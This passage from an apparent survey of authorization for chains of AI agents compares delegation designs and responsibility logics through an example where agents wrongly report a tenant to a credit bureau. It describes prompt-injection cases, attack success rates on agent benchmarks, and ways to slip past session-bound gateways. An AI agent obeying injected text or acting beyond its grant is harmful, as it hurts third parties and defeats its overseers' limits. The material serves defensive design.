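The nested "act" claim records the chain of delegation, but it doesn't limit C. It contains identities but no scopes or expiry times, so it gives the bureau no limits to intersect. If the server had also let C correct every tenant's credit file, the claim would be the same. The standard recommends restricting scope, but it does not require the new token's scope to stay within the old one's. Muruaga makes the general point that recording a chain of delegation does not attenuate the authority passed along it.

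Under RFC 8693, the bureau must base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the bureau may not use the history even to refuse a request. If B's operator had a bad record, the bureau would have to ignore it. In the calculus of 1993, the bureau could refuse any report that had passed through a company with such a record.

The "act" claim therefore identifies the agents without narrowing their authority, and a macaroon does the reverse.

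*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is another draft standard, meant to combine the two. At each hop, the authorization server must check that the requested scope is a subset of the delegator's, and it adds a signed record of the handover to the token. It can also pause for Mara to approve a new delegate. But the records may leave out the scope, in which case the bureau would see only C's final scope and have to trust that the server had checked the earlier ones. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related gap in RFC 8693, which doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path from one exchange to the next.

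### Checking the whole chain at each request

In all these designs, tokens issued earlier carry the authority. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), Ibrahim and Li of Huawei instead record authority in a central graph and use it to decide, each time an agent requests an action, whether the agent is authorized. They distinguish six types of delegation.

| Type | Example from the letting agency |
|---|---|
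| Full | A may do anything that Mara may do. |
| Scoped | B may report tenants but not send reminders. |
| Conditional | C may file reports only from servers in the EU. |
| Depth-bounded | B may pass the work on once, but C may not. |
| Temporal | A's authority ends on Friday. |
| Group | A may act only if two of three managers approve. |

Their core model handles some of the six better than others. Conditions and expiry times attach directly to a delegation. A depth limit requires a separate set of rules for each level, which is practical only for small limits. The model cannot count approvals, so a trusted component has to count them before anyone adds a group delegation to the graph.

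The graph builds on relationship-based access control, in which permissions follow from links between people and things. Mara may file reports, for example, because she manages the arrears account. Ibrahim and Li add agents, the delegations between them, and sessions, each of which is one running instance of an agent. Every session belongs to a work area, such as a project or department, and smaller areas sit inside larger ones. (They call these areas "scopes", but the word has a broader meaning here.) An agent gets a permission only if it belongs to two sets at once:

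allowed agents = (agents with an active session in a suitable work area) ∩ (agents reachable by delegation from a human who has the permission)

When C asks to file a report on the arrears account, the engine looks for a human who is allowed to do so and finds Mara. It follows the delegations from Mara to A, B and C, and checks that every condition on them holds at that moment. Then it checks that C has an active session in the account's work area or in a larger area that contains it. If any of these checks fails, the engine refuses the request.

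Ibrahim and Li prove that the design is sound for any existing access policy that meets six conditions:

- The names of the new types and relations do not already occur in the policy.
- Every chain of delegation starts from a human.
- That human already has the permission under the original policy.
- No agent is also one of the policy's original users.
- The combined rules do not define permissions in a circle.
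- If the new rules pass a permission from a folder down to its contents, the original policy does too.

Under these conditions, people keep exactly the access they had before. Whenever an agent has a permission, some human has it under the original policy, a valid chain runs from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a suitable area. This is because the agent was never a user under the original policy, so the permission must come from the intersection. One of the two intersected sets guarantees the session, and the other guarantees the chain.

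The fourth condition is easy to break. If the agency had let C log in with an employee's old account to save time, the engine would treat C as a person and the proof would no longer cover C.

A larger gap between this theorem and attenuation is that the theorem limits C to what Mara may do, but not to what B may do. Suppose B's session covers only the agency's northern office, while C's covers the whole agency. C could then report tenants in the south, which B could not, and the theorem would still hold. A condition on B's delegation to C could prevent this, because every condition along a path has to hold, but somebody would have to write it. Ibrahim and Li list a formal treatment of attenuation as future work.

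They also measured how much their additions slow down an access system. They built artificial datasets modelled on Google Drive and Slack, in 13 sizes from about a hundred links to 786,000, and ran 1,000 operations on each. The median check took 1.00 to 1.32 times as long as without agents, and stayed under seven milliseconds. The mean rose more, to 2.2 times the original in the largest Drive dataset, so a minority of checks were much slower. Memory use was 0.95 to 1.20 times the original. Adding a delegation along with a session took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds.

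For most office software these delays are negligible. But the longest chains in the test had three hops, the same as Mara's, so the results don't show how the delays grow in longer chains. The datasets were also simpler than a real company's records.

Organisation may be a bigger obstacle than speed, because the design assumes a central engine that all the agents can reach and trust. Mara's chain involves the letting agency, the company that runs C, and the bureau, and it is not clear which of them would host the graph or why the others would accept its answers.

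### Expiry, depth limits and withdrawal

Under the intersection rule, the earliest expiry time on the path applies. Macaroons enforce this automatically, but RFC 8693 does not, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. The server may consider A's Friday deadline when it issues B's token, but it does not have to. Liu and colleagues recommend that delegated tokens last 5 to 15 minutes, so Mara's agents would have to keep renewing theirs until Friday.

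Depth limits need care because designers number them differently. In Delegation Logic, a depth of 1 forbids the delegate from passing authority on. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, 0 forbids this and 1 allows one further hop. Liu and colleagues suggest a maximum of five hops, partly to keep tokens small. Each of their records adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five could take up more than half of the eight kilobytes that many web servers allow for request headers. A plain macaroon cannot enforce a depth limit because any holder can pass on a copy.

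Suppose Mara loses confidence in A on Wednesday morning and withdraws its authority. What happens to B and C depends on the design.

| Design | How the withdrawal takes effect | What B and C can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain macaroon | the bureau deletes the secret key K | nothing once K is gone; until then, everything in their grants |
| Macaroon that requires a fresh proof | a revocation service stops issuing proofs | act until their current proofs expire |
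| RFC 8693 | the authorization server cancels A's token | by default, use their own tokens until those expire |
| Liu and colleagues | the authorization server cancels A's token | officially nothing; in practice, perhaps act for up to 15 minutes |
| Ibrahim and Li | somebody deletes the link from Mara to A | nothing from the next check, unless another valid chain reaches them |

Deleting K also disables Mara's own macaroon and every other one derived from it. The bureau could avoid this by issuing a separate macaroon for each agent Mara appoints. Requiring fresh proofs is more precise. If Mara puts that requirement in A's macaroon, B and C inherit it and cannot remove it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that such proofs can be valid for as little as a few seconds.

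RFC 8693 gives the worst result for Mara, because A loses its authority while the two agents below it carry on. A server may pass the cancellation down the chain, but the standard leaves this to each implementation. Liu and colleagues would require every token derived from A's to become invalid too. The bureau would still have to find out. It can ask the authorization server about each token, or accept the delay and rely on the tokens expiring soon. Li, Wang and colleagues leave open how the bureau would learn of a withdrawal under their scheme. This is awkward because one of its main advantages is that the bureau need not contact the authorization server about each handover.

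The central graph does best here, since it has no old tokens to track down. But the last entry in the table includes an exception. If another manager with the same permission has also delegated work to B, the engine will find that second chain and let B and C continue. Ibrahim and Li also suggest storing intermediate results to speed up checks, but this would bring back some of the delay unless the engine discards those results promptly.

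None of these methods undoes what the agents have already done. If C filed the report on Tuesday and Mara withdraws A's authority on Wednesday, Tom's entry stays at the bureau, and somebody has to ask for a correction.

### Who decides which scope is narrower

All of this depends on being able to tell whether one scope lies below another. This is easy for numbers and dates. For actions, a computer needs a list showing, for example, that "file a report" falls under "manage credit records", and the bureau and the agency may have different lists. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that attenuation needs such an ordering, that the ordering differs between domains, and that their framework leaves it to whoever writes the policy.

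Descriptions of people are even harder to compare. Suppose A is allowed to report "tenants in arrears" and lets B report "tenants who owe more than a month's rent". If the agency doesn't count tenants with an agreed payment plan as in arrears, B is allowed to report some people whom A is not, even though B's scope sounds narrower. Neither scope falls within the other, so the handover is invalid.

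Li, Wang and colleagues would have the bureau reject any chain unless the bureau can establish that each scope is no broader than the one before. This is safe, but it will block some legitimate work where nobody has written rules for comparing scopes. Their draft doesn't supply such rules for scopes specific to one application. Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison may be impractical to compute for policies written in a rich language. In that case, they let the receiving server rely on the first server's signature as evidence that the first server made the comparison. Work can then continue, but the receiving server can no longer catch a mistake by the first one.

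In Mara's chain the comparison is trivial because A and B copied the words "tenants in arrears" into their grants unchanged, so every handover passes whether or not Tom owes rent.

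## Why narrowing fails when agents interpret instructions

Each handover check compares the grant an agent received with the one it passes on. Every check in Mara's chain passed, but agents can pass every check and still do something nobody meant to allow. Mara's instruction may have a purpose that no list of actions captures. Several narrow grants may add up to a wide one. An outsider's text may steer an agent whose authority is genuine. An agent may also lose a limit when it summarises the job for the next agent. Each failure breaks a different assumption, and fixing one rarely helps with the others.

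### Purposes that no scope captures

Suppose Mara types "chase late rents" and leaves the rest to A. Her grant covers both reminders and reports, so when a tenant is two days late, A could send a polite email or have the tenant reported to the credit bureau. Mara almost certainly wanted the email. The ordering of scopes cannot determine this, because it compares sets of actions, numbers and dates, and "chase late rents" is none of these. Attenuation depends on somebody having already turned the instruction into a scope correctly.

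Often a model selects the scope of an agent's authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of recent designs, notes that this can happen even where cryptography prevents later agents from widening the scope. The signatures then protect a scope based on the model's guess about what Mara meant. Surapani and colleagues add that the arrangement is circular because the system that needs limits also writes them, and a manipulated instruction could lead it to write loose limits.

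Muruaga instead has the person who starts the session declare its purpose in advance, in a form that software can check. The declaration lists the permitted kinds of action, the files or accounts they may touch, and outright prohibitions, which override everything else. It also states the objective in words, but the software matches the lists. This is the last of six checks that a gateway outside the model applies to every action:

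1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The action falls within the narrowed scope and the remaining budgets, and completes no forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. The gateway can store a record of the action before it happens.
6. The action fits the declared purpose.

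Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, and assumed that the model had already failed. In each of 609 combinations of task and attack, the test software inserted an action chosen by an attacker after the agent's first legitimate tool call. The purpose check cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as false bookings, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

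Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user. Twelve of these created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. The gateway could check that the task called for that kind of action, but not that the specific action was wrong. The letting agency has the same problem, because "report a tenant" covers both the right report and the report on Tom.

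A more specific declaration would help, such as one that allows reports only after 30 days and two reminders, but Mara would have to think of it. Surapani and colleagues suggest that the system could propose a scope in plain language for her to approve, which would take her attention, or offer templates for common tasks, which would be less flexible. For an agency that does the same job every week, a template looks like the better choice. Some transactions, such as purchases, are easier to specify because they have a price and a seller, while "chase" could mean almost anything. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google that cryptographically ties an agent's purchase to a person's authorization.

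Whatever the method, some gap will probably remain between what a person meant to authorize and what the agent does. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes that companies treat a persistent gap like a known software flaw by recording it, assigning it an owner, and deciding whether to fix or accept it.

### Three sub-agents and one limit

Suppose A may file 40 reports and gives three sub-agents, B₁, B₂ and B₃, a limit of 20 each. Each handover narrows the authority, since 20 is less than 40, but together the sub-agents can file 60 reports.

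The rule fails because it compares each delegate with its delegator and never with the other delegates. As when B shares its limit with C, what Mara needs is a condition on the total. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the reports that the three have filed, and A files none itself, then

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≤ 40

A shared counter enforces this. It starts at 40, and each sub-agent must take a unit from it before filing. If B₁ files 20 reports and B₂ files 15, B₃ can file only five, although its own grant allows 20. The counter has to check and subtract in a single step. Otherwise, with one unit left, B₂ and B₃ could both read "1" before either subtracted, and both would file. Muruaga's proofs depend on the same precaution when several sub-agents work at once.

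The counter's main drawback is that every sub-agent must be able to reach it. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that no design avoids this. Suppose the network fails with one unit left, and B₂ and B₃ can no longer communicate. B₃ cannot tell whether B₂ has spent the unit. If B₃ files, it may overspend, and if it waits, the unit may go unused.

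A can avoid the dependence by dividing the 40 in advance, say into 14, 13 and 13, so that each sub-agent can carry on alone. But if B₁ finds 18 tenants to report and B₃ finds only three, B₁ has to stop at 14 while B₃ holds ten units it doesn't need, and moving any of them to B₁ requires contact again.

Lost replies cause a subtler problem. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and gives each of two workers permission to make one. The first worker pays. The second sends its request but gets no reply, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and takes back the permission. The first worker uses it to make another payment, and then the second worker's delayed payment goes through. The workers have now made three payments when only two were allowed, although each step looked reasonable.

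Their remedy is to keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is reliable evidence that it did or didn't happen. If no evidence ever arrives, that unit of the budget can never be used again. This rule kept spending within the budget in their simulations of crashes, repeated messages and late completions, but they did not test it in a live deployment. In Mara's chain, the rule might make a few of the 40 reports permanently unusable, which seems acceptable for a task that can damage people's credit. It would not have helped Tom, because one faulty report was enough to harm him.

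### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Mara lets A read the rent ledger and send messages to tenants. Neither permission is alarming, but together they allow A to send the ledger to a stranger. Checking each action separately is enough only if a series of acceptable actions is itself acceptable.

Muruaga's gateway therefore keeps a list of forbidden pairs of actions and a history of what the session has done. Once an agent has taken one action in a pair, the gateway refuses the other. This provably works because the first action is always in the history by the time an agent attempts the second. The proof holds only if the list contains at least one necessary pair for every outcome the company wants to prevent, the list stays fixed during the session, and the gateway checks actions one at a time.

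The first requirement matters most. On InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents, the full list of pairs stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of them succeeded. Correct labels matter too. In another collection, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two tools that send data out were labeled "write". Even with the full list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm cases succeeded because they needed only one permitted action, not a combination.

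An agent can read a document, copy it into a new file and send that file to a colleague without completing any forbidden pair of actions. Muruaga adds rules for longer, ordered sequences to catch this. But the history covers only one session, so an attacker who reads in one session and sends in the next can get past the gateway.

The letting agency faces a further difficulty, because A's job requires both reading the ledger and sending messages. Muruaga's design lifts the ban on a pair of actions when the declared purpose authorizes both, which would let A work but remove this protection against a leak. Muruaga leaves checks on the contents of individual actions to other tools, so somebody would have to add a separate check that each reminder goes to the right tenant and contains only that tenant's debt.

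The strict settings that improved safety also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points across 949 pairings of task and attack. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person was available to approve risky actions.

Blocking combinations of actions still doesn't limit what an agent can work out. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an assistant combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that none of them discloses. Database researchers know a version of this problem, in which several harmless queries together reveal a protected fact. The survey rates ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements. Limiting accumulated information is the only requirement on which no family rates better than "partial". The ratings are two researchers' judgements of the papers they reviewed, but it is hard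 to see how a list of permitted tools could set such a limit.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

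The compiler had the right to touch that file, although the customer did not. It held authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy asks who was to blame and finds no fault in the code that wrote the output. That code was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the company later gave the compiler its extra permission.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

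The logics of authority offer a similar remedy, since a program can state whether it is acting for somebody else or on its own behalf. This works if the program can identify the source of each request. A language model receives Mara's instructions, the ledger and tenants' emails as one body of text, and nothing guarantees that it will keep them apart. An outsider can exploit this by writing text that the model follows as if its user had written it, which security researchers call prompt injection. If B reads tenants' emails, a message from one tenant might lead it to have another tenant reported. B's signature would be genuine, and the bureau's proof would still succeed.

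Surapani and colleagues analyse such cases using two separate graphs. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and the information graph records where content came from and where it went.

| Party | In the delegation graph | In the information graph |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | start of the chain | source of the instructions |
| B | delegate of A and delegator of C | reader of emails and the ledger, writer of C's record |
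| Ledger | something A and B may read | source of names, addresses and debts |
| Tenant who emails | absent | source of text that B reads |
| Credit bureau | recipient of C's request | recipient of C's record |

The tenant can influence what C files without appearing in the delegation graph, so a check on that graph alone will miss the attack. It will also miss what happened to Tom, which involved no attacker. His chain of delegation was valid, but in the information graph the record had two sources, his namesake's debt and his own personal details. Software that kept each detail attached to its row in the ledger could have rejected the combination.

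Current models resist prompt injection most of the time. Muruaga cites a test of 13 leading models against 272,000 attacks, in which 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker can usually try again, so even a 0.5% success rate is worrying if the agent can file credit reports.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from the assumption that an attacker fully controls the model's output. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that obtains wider permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derive eight requirements:

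- A verifiable trail leads back to a person's grant.
- Authority only narrows at each hop.
- A token works only for the agent that received it.
- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- Withdrawals of authority reach every checkpoint promptly.
- The log reveals tampering.
- The decision to permit an action happens outside the model.

By their count, three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, meet none of these requirements by default. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They also read the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. It meets one requirement fully and five in part, but does not narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next. None of the three toolkits is presented as an authorization system, so the finding is mainly a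 warning to developers who assume that somebody else has built one.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handover. It stopped their four test attacks, resisted 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. The researchers did not test it with a live model. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

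The reduction from 8,100 actions to 1.5 is valuable, but the 1.5 that remain may be the harmful ones. If C's task is to report tenants, a hijacked C can still report the wrong one. Muruaga's results have the same pattern. When attackers' actions were inserted directly, attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and never with it. The attacks that still succeeded with the gateway in place mostly resembled the task.

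The most promising response is to check the information graph as well. Software can label each piece of text by its source and require fresh approval when an agent that has read an outsider's text tries to send or delete something or make a payment. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request for salary data. Without having to recognise the text as malicious, the software blocks the agent from fetching or sending the data, because neither action was part of the task and an outsider's text prompted both.

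This works less well when outsiders' text ought to affect the decision. A tenant who writes "I paid on Monday" may be telling the truth, and a fair agency would consider the claim before reporting anyone. A label shows that the claim came from the tenant, but somebody still has to check whether it is true.

### Limits that agents forget

A proof of permission relies on every relevant grant and withdrawal being available and current when the agent acts. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* warns that authority that was valid when issued may have lapsed, or no longer match its original meaning, by the time an agent uses it. The risk grows when agents pass on summaries instead of records.

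A summary of permissions can easily omit who granted them. Suppose Mara authorizes A to file reports, and A authorizes B to do the same. In a second version, Mara also authorizes B directly. "A and B may file reports" is a correct summary of both versions. If Mara then withdraws A's authority, along with everything that depends on it, B must stop in the first version but may continue in the second. The summary doesn't show which version is true, so it can't be used to determine whether B must stop.

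Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, work out how many such distinctions a system must remember. Take the chain from Mara to A to B to C. Three further grants are possible without changing who can pass authority to whom: Mara to B, Mara to C, and A to C. Each may be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 histories that look the same now but can require different decisions later. For N agents the number is at least

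2^(N(N−1)/2)

With ten agents, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible histories. Recording which one happened takes only 45 bits, about as much storage as six letters of text, so the difficulty lies more in knowing what to keep than in having enough memory.

To test models, Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of stories with the same current permissions, the same later withdrawal and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both stories correctly. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history and none when it had an extract of 256 tokens (word fragments). A fixed rule had produced the extracts, and they were identical within each pair, so the model failed because the information it needed was missing, not because it reasoned badly.

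In a second test, models wrote their own notes. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 each read a history in eight parts, carrying forward at most 1,024 tokens of memory. They then had to apply a withdrawal they had not known about. The table gives the number of pairs solved out of 96.

| Information available | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record of grants | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| The model's own notes | 57 | 61 |

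The exact record always fitted within the 1,024 tokens, so lack of space doesn't explain the lower scores. Some notes were wrong, and the model sometimes misused notes that were good enough. Gemma's notes about expired grants passed a mechanical check in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered correctly in only 15 of those 30. Better summaries would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The safest course is to check permission without relying on the agent's memory. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues ran Qwen through 128 episodes in which its decisions took effect directly, and 128 in which a gate first checked them against a trusted record of grants. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight took effect without the gate, and none did with it. The gate needs an up-to-date record, and Choi and colleagues did not test what happens when the record is out of date.

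A gate can also enforce only what the record contains. Suppose Mara tells A in conversation to leave out tenants with an agreed payment plan, and A omits this when it summarises the job for B. The formal grant still covers "tenants in arrears", so if the agency counts those tenants as in arrears, every report on them will pass the gate. For the gate to enforce Mara's exception, the grant has to include it in terms the gate can check.

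### Where to put the check

Most of these repairs need a checkpoint that the agents cannot avoid, and Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place it. A check beside the model has access to the task and the proposed action, but an agent may be able to reach the tool by another route. A check at the credit bureau is hard to avoid, but it receives little more than a token and a report. Only a check near the orchestrator, with access to the information graph, can detect that a stranger's email prompted the request. The survey therefore recommends several layers of checks.

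The survey names two main unresolved gaps. No standard yet ensures that every action passes through an independent check, and there is no limit on accumulated information. The survey also calls for a shared vocabulary for describing tasks, so that a receiving system can determine what a grant was for. Withdrawing a grant mid-task remains difficult, because credentials expire at a set time rather than when the task is finished or cancelled.

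Surapani and colleagues apply their seven requirements to three arrangements. Two, each within a single organisation, do reasonably well on expiry and on checking individual requests, but neither narrows authority between agents. The third is a hypothetical chain between companies that share no identity system, policy language or log, and it meets none of the requirements. Mara's chain has the same structure. The bureau receives a credential that shows C may report tenants, but not why C chose Tom.

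## Logics that pass responsibility along the chain

C's credential shows the bureau that C may report tenants, but not who is responsible for the reports. A separate group of logics has a symbol for responsibility, so a formula can mean "Mara is responsible for this" rather than "Mara may do this". Either can be true without the other. Mara can have permission to file reports and never file one, and an agent can be responsible for a report it had no authority to make.

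In Norman and Reed's logic of delegation, a person who gets something done through others is responsible for the result. Philosophers in an older tradition define action so strictly that nobody can see to it that somebody else does something. The two approaches disagree, then, about whether Mara is responsible for what C does.

### Results, actions and the rules for both

Norman and Reed use two operators. S_x p means that x is responsible for achieving a state of affairs p, such as the reports having reached the bureau. T_x α means that x is responsible for the performance of an action α, such as filing the reports. Neither formula specifies whether x acts in person. With both operators, Mara can delegate a result and leave the method open, or delegate an act without mentioning its purpose.

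These are the main rules for S. The sign ¬ means "not", and the other signs are those of the logics of authority.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | S_x p ⊃ p | If x is responsible for p, then p is the case. |
| Conjunction | S_x (p ∧ q) ≡ (S_x p ∧ S_x q) | Responsibility for two things together is responsibility for each. |
| Consistency | S_x p ⊃ ¬S_x ¬p | Nobody is responsible for both p and its opposite. |
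| Equivalents | from p ≡ q, infer S_x p ≡ S_x q | If p and q are provably equivalent, responsibility for one is responsibility for the other. |
| Acting through another | S_x S_y p ⊃ S_x p | If x is responsible for y's being responsible for p, then x is responsible for p. |

The success rule makes S narrower than the everyday word "responsible". In ordinary English, Mara can be responsible for getting accurate reports filed and fail to do it, but in this logic, if the reports turn out to be inaccurate, nobody was responsible for their being accurate, because S_x p is false whenever p is false. Norman and Reed record unmet duties separately, as commitments. An order creates a commitment for whoever receives it, whether or not the receiver honours it.

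Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, traces the last rule to the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, or "whoever acts through another acts himself". Chellas also shows that the rule follows from just two assumptions. By the success rule, if A is responsible for the reports being filed, then they are filed. The other assumption is that people are responsible for whatever follows logically from what they are responsible for. So if Mara is responsible for A being responsible for the reports being filed, she is also responsible for their being filed.

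Norman and Reed's other rules already commit them to that supposition. When p implies q, p is equivalent to "p and q", so anyone responsible for p is responsible for both, and therefore for q. They could have proved the maxim for states instead of assuming it, but they do need a separate axiom for actions, S_x T_y α ⊃ T_x α. Anyone who thinks Mara isn't responsible for what A achieves must give up either success or responsibility for logical consequences, or deny that she was ever responsible for A's responsibility.

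### From C back to Mara

Let d stand for "the tenants in arrears are reported", and suppose for now that the agents report the right people.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S_Mara S_A S_B S_C d | premise: each party got the next to take responsibility |
| 2 | S_Mara S_B S_C d | line 1, acting through another |
| 3 | S_Mara S_C d | line 2, acting through another |
| 4 | S_Mara d | line 3, acting through another |
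| 5 | S_A S_B S_C d | line 1, success |
| 6 | S_A d | line 5, acting through another, twice |
| 7 | S_B S_C d | line 5, success |
| 8 | S_B d | line 7, acting through another |
| 9 | S_C d | line 7, success |

All four parties are responsible for d, and the logic cannot divide responsibility into shares. Each extra delegation makes one more party responsible without reducing anyone else's responsibility.

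Unlike responsibility in Norman and Reed's sense, control does not stay with an agent who passes it on. In the logic of *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014), exactly one agent controls each variable, and an agent that gives a variable away can no longer set it. If "file the report" were such a variable and passed from Mara to A to B to C, Mara would keep her responsibility but could no longer decide whether a report went out. She would still have exercised what van der Hoek and colleagues call second-order control, which is control over what others control.

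The premise in line 1 comes from the orders and how the agents carry them out. Norman and Reed borrow the idea of whole-hearted satisfaction from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. B satisfies A's order whole-heartedly if, from the moment of the order, B always has a strategy for fulfilling it and acts on that strategy. This excludes results that happen by accident or would have happened anyway. The strategy may be to give the order to someone else. If C satisfies B's order, B is responsible for C's responsibility, and B has thereby satisfied A's order. The same step then passes responsibility from A to Mara.

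A delegator can forbid further delegation. To make B do the work itself, A would order B to be responsible for the filing and not to be responsible for anyone else being responsible for it. C might still file the same reports for another client without putting B in breach, because B would have had no part in it. Norman and Reed's condition is subtler than the depth limits in Delegation Logic because it restricts what B brings about rather than how far authority can be passed on.

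### Tom was not part of the task

Let t stand for "Tom is reported". Mara is responsible for d, the reporting of tenants in arrears. Does it follow that she is responsible for t?

The rule for equivalents doesn't extend Mara's responsibility to the reporting of Tom. It allows a change of wording, so if the agency defines "in arrears" as "behind with the rent", Mara is equally responsible for the reporting of tenants who are behind with the rent. But no definition makes reporting Tom part of reporting the tenants in arrears. B only believed that it was, and the rule doesn't allow substitutions based on belief.

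Logical consequence doesn't make Mara responsible for t either. It follows from d that if Tom is in arrears, he is reported, and Mara is responsible for that conditional. To be responsible for t as well, she would also have to be responsible for Tom's being in arrears, and he isn't in arrears.

But this argument excludes too much. Suppose a tenant called Ana really does owe rent. Mara is responsible for the statement "if Ana is in arrears, she is reported", but not for Ana's arrears, which arose because Ana didn't pay. So the rules don't make Mara responsible for the report on Ana, even though it is the kind of report she asked for.

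Chellas discusses a similar puzzle from Nuel Belnap, one of the founders of the stricter tradition. "I see to it that an injured man is bandaged" implies that somebody is injured, but the speaker did not see to it that anybody was injured. Belnap concluded that people don't see to everything that follows from what they see to. Chellas blames the translation into symbols. He takes the sentence to mean that there is an injured man and the speaker sees to *his* being bandaged, so the injury is not part of what the speaker sees to.

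We can rewrite Mara's task in the same way: for each tenant in arrears, Mara is responsible for that tenant being reported. This version covers Ana and still leaves out Tom.

The rules make B and C responsible for reporting Tom. Whoever performs an action is normally responsible for it, although Norman and Reed allow exceptions, such as people who were not of sound mind. C filed the report. B had sent Tom's record to C for filing, so B was responsible for C's responsibility, and therefore for the act. A never ordered a report on Tom or on anyone who owed nothing, so the same reasoning can't be extended from B to A. The rules therefore leave open whether A and Mara are responsible.

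A small change in the task reverses this. If Mara had asked for reports on "everyone B finds to be in arrears", reporting Tom would fulfil the order, because B found him to be in arrears, and responsibility would pass all the way up to Mara. In practice, instructions to agents work much like this second wording, because an agent can only act on what it finds. An agency that writes "tenants in arrears" and relies on B to identify them hasn't obviously done anything different from one that writes "everyone B finds to be in arrears".

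Even for B and C, the responsibility covers the report but not Tom's loss of the loan. Norman and Reed deliberately omit any rule linking an action to its effects, because that would require a model of what causes what.

### Seeing to it that someone else sees to it

The stricter tradition is called STIT, from "sees to it that". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces it back to Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote around 1100 about doing as making something so or not so. In 1969, Chellas published the first such logic with an explicit account of truth. On that account, x sees to it that p if p is true in every world "under the control of" x. Belnap complained that nobody had explained what this control was. He and Michael Perloff replaced the idea of control with a model of time as a tree of possible futures, in which a choice rules out some of the branches.

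In their original logic, x sees to it that p if an earlier choice by x guaranteed p, whatever anyone else did, and p could still have turned out false when x made that choice.

They also assume that agents choose independently, so every combination of the options open to different agents is possible. Surprisingly, this means that A can't see to it that B sees to it that the reports go out. Suppose A could. There must then be a possible course of events in which the reports don't go out and B makes a choice that doesn't guarantee them. Because choices are independent, B could make that choice while A does the same thing as before. B would then not have seen to the reports, so A's choice can't have guaranteed that B would.

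It makes no difference if A chooses first. In STIT logics, no agent can choose between futures that have not yet separated. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) keeps this condition along with independence. If A gives its instruction on Monday, all of B's options for Tuesday are still open, including carrying it out incorrectly.

Some versions drop the requirement that the result could have been otherwise. A can then make B see to something only if it was bound to happen anyway. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) point out in *Action theories* that this principle is equivalent to the independence of the two agents, so avoiding it means giving up independence.

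Belnap and Perloff's logic therefore contains the maxim about acting through another, but "If Mara sees to it that A sees to it, then Mara sees to it" is true only because the "if" part is always false. Chellas calls this result "astonishing" and "disturbing", and asks why one person should not be able to see to it that another does something, for example in a chain of command.

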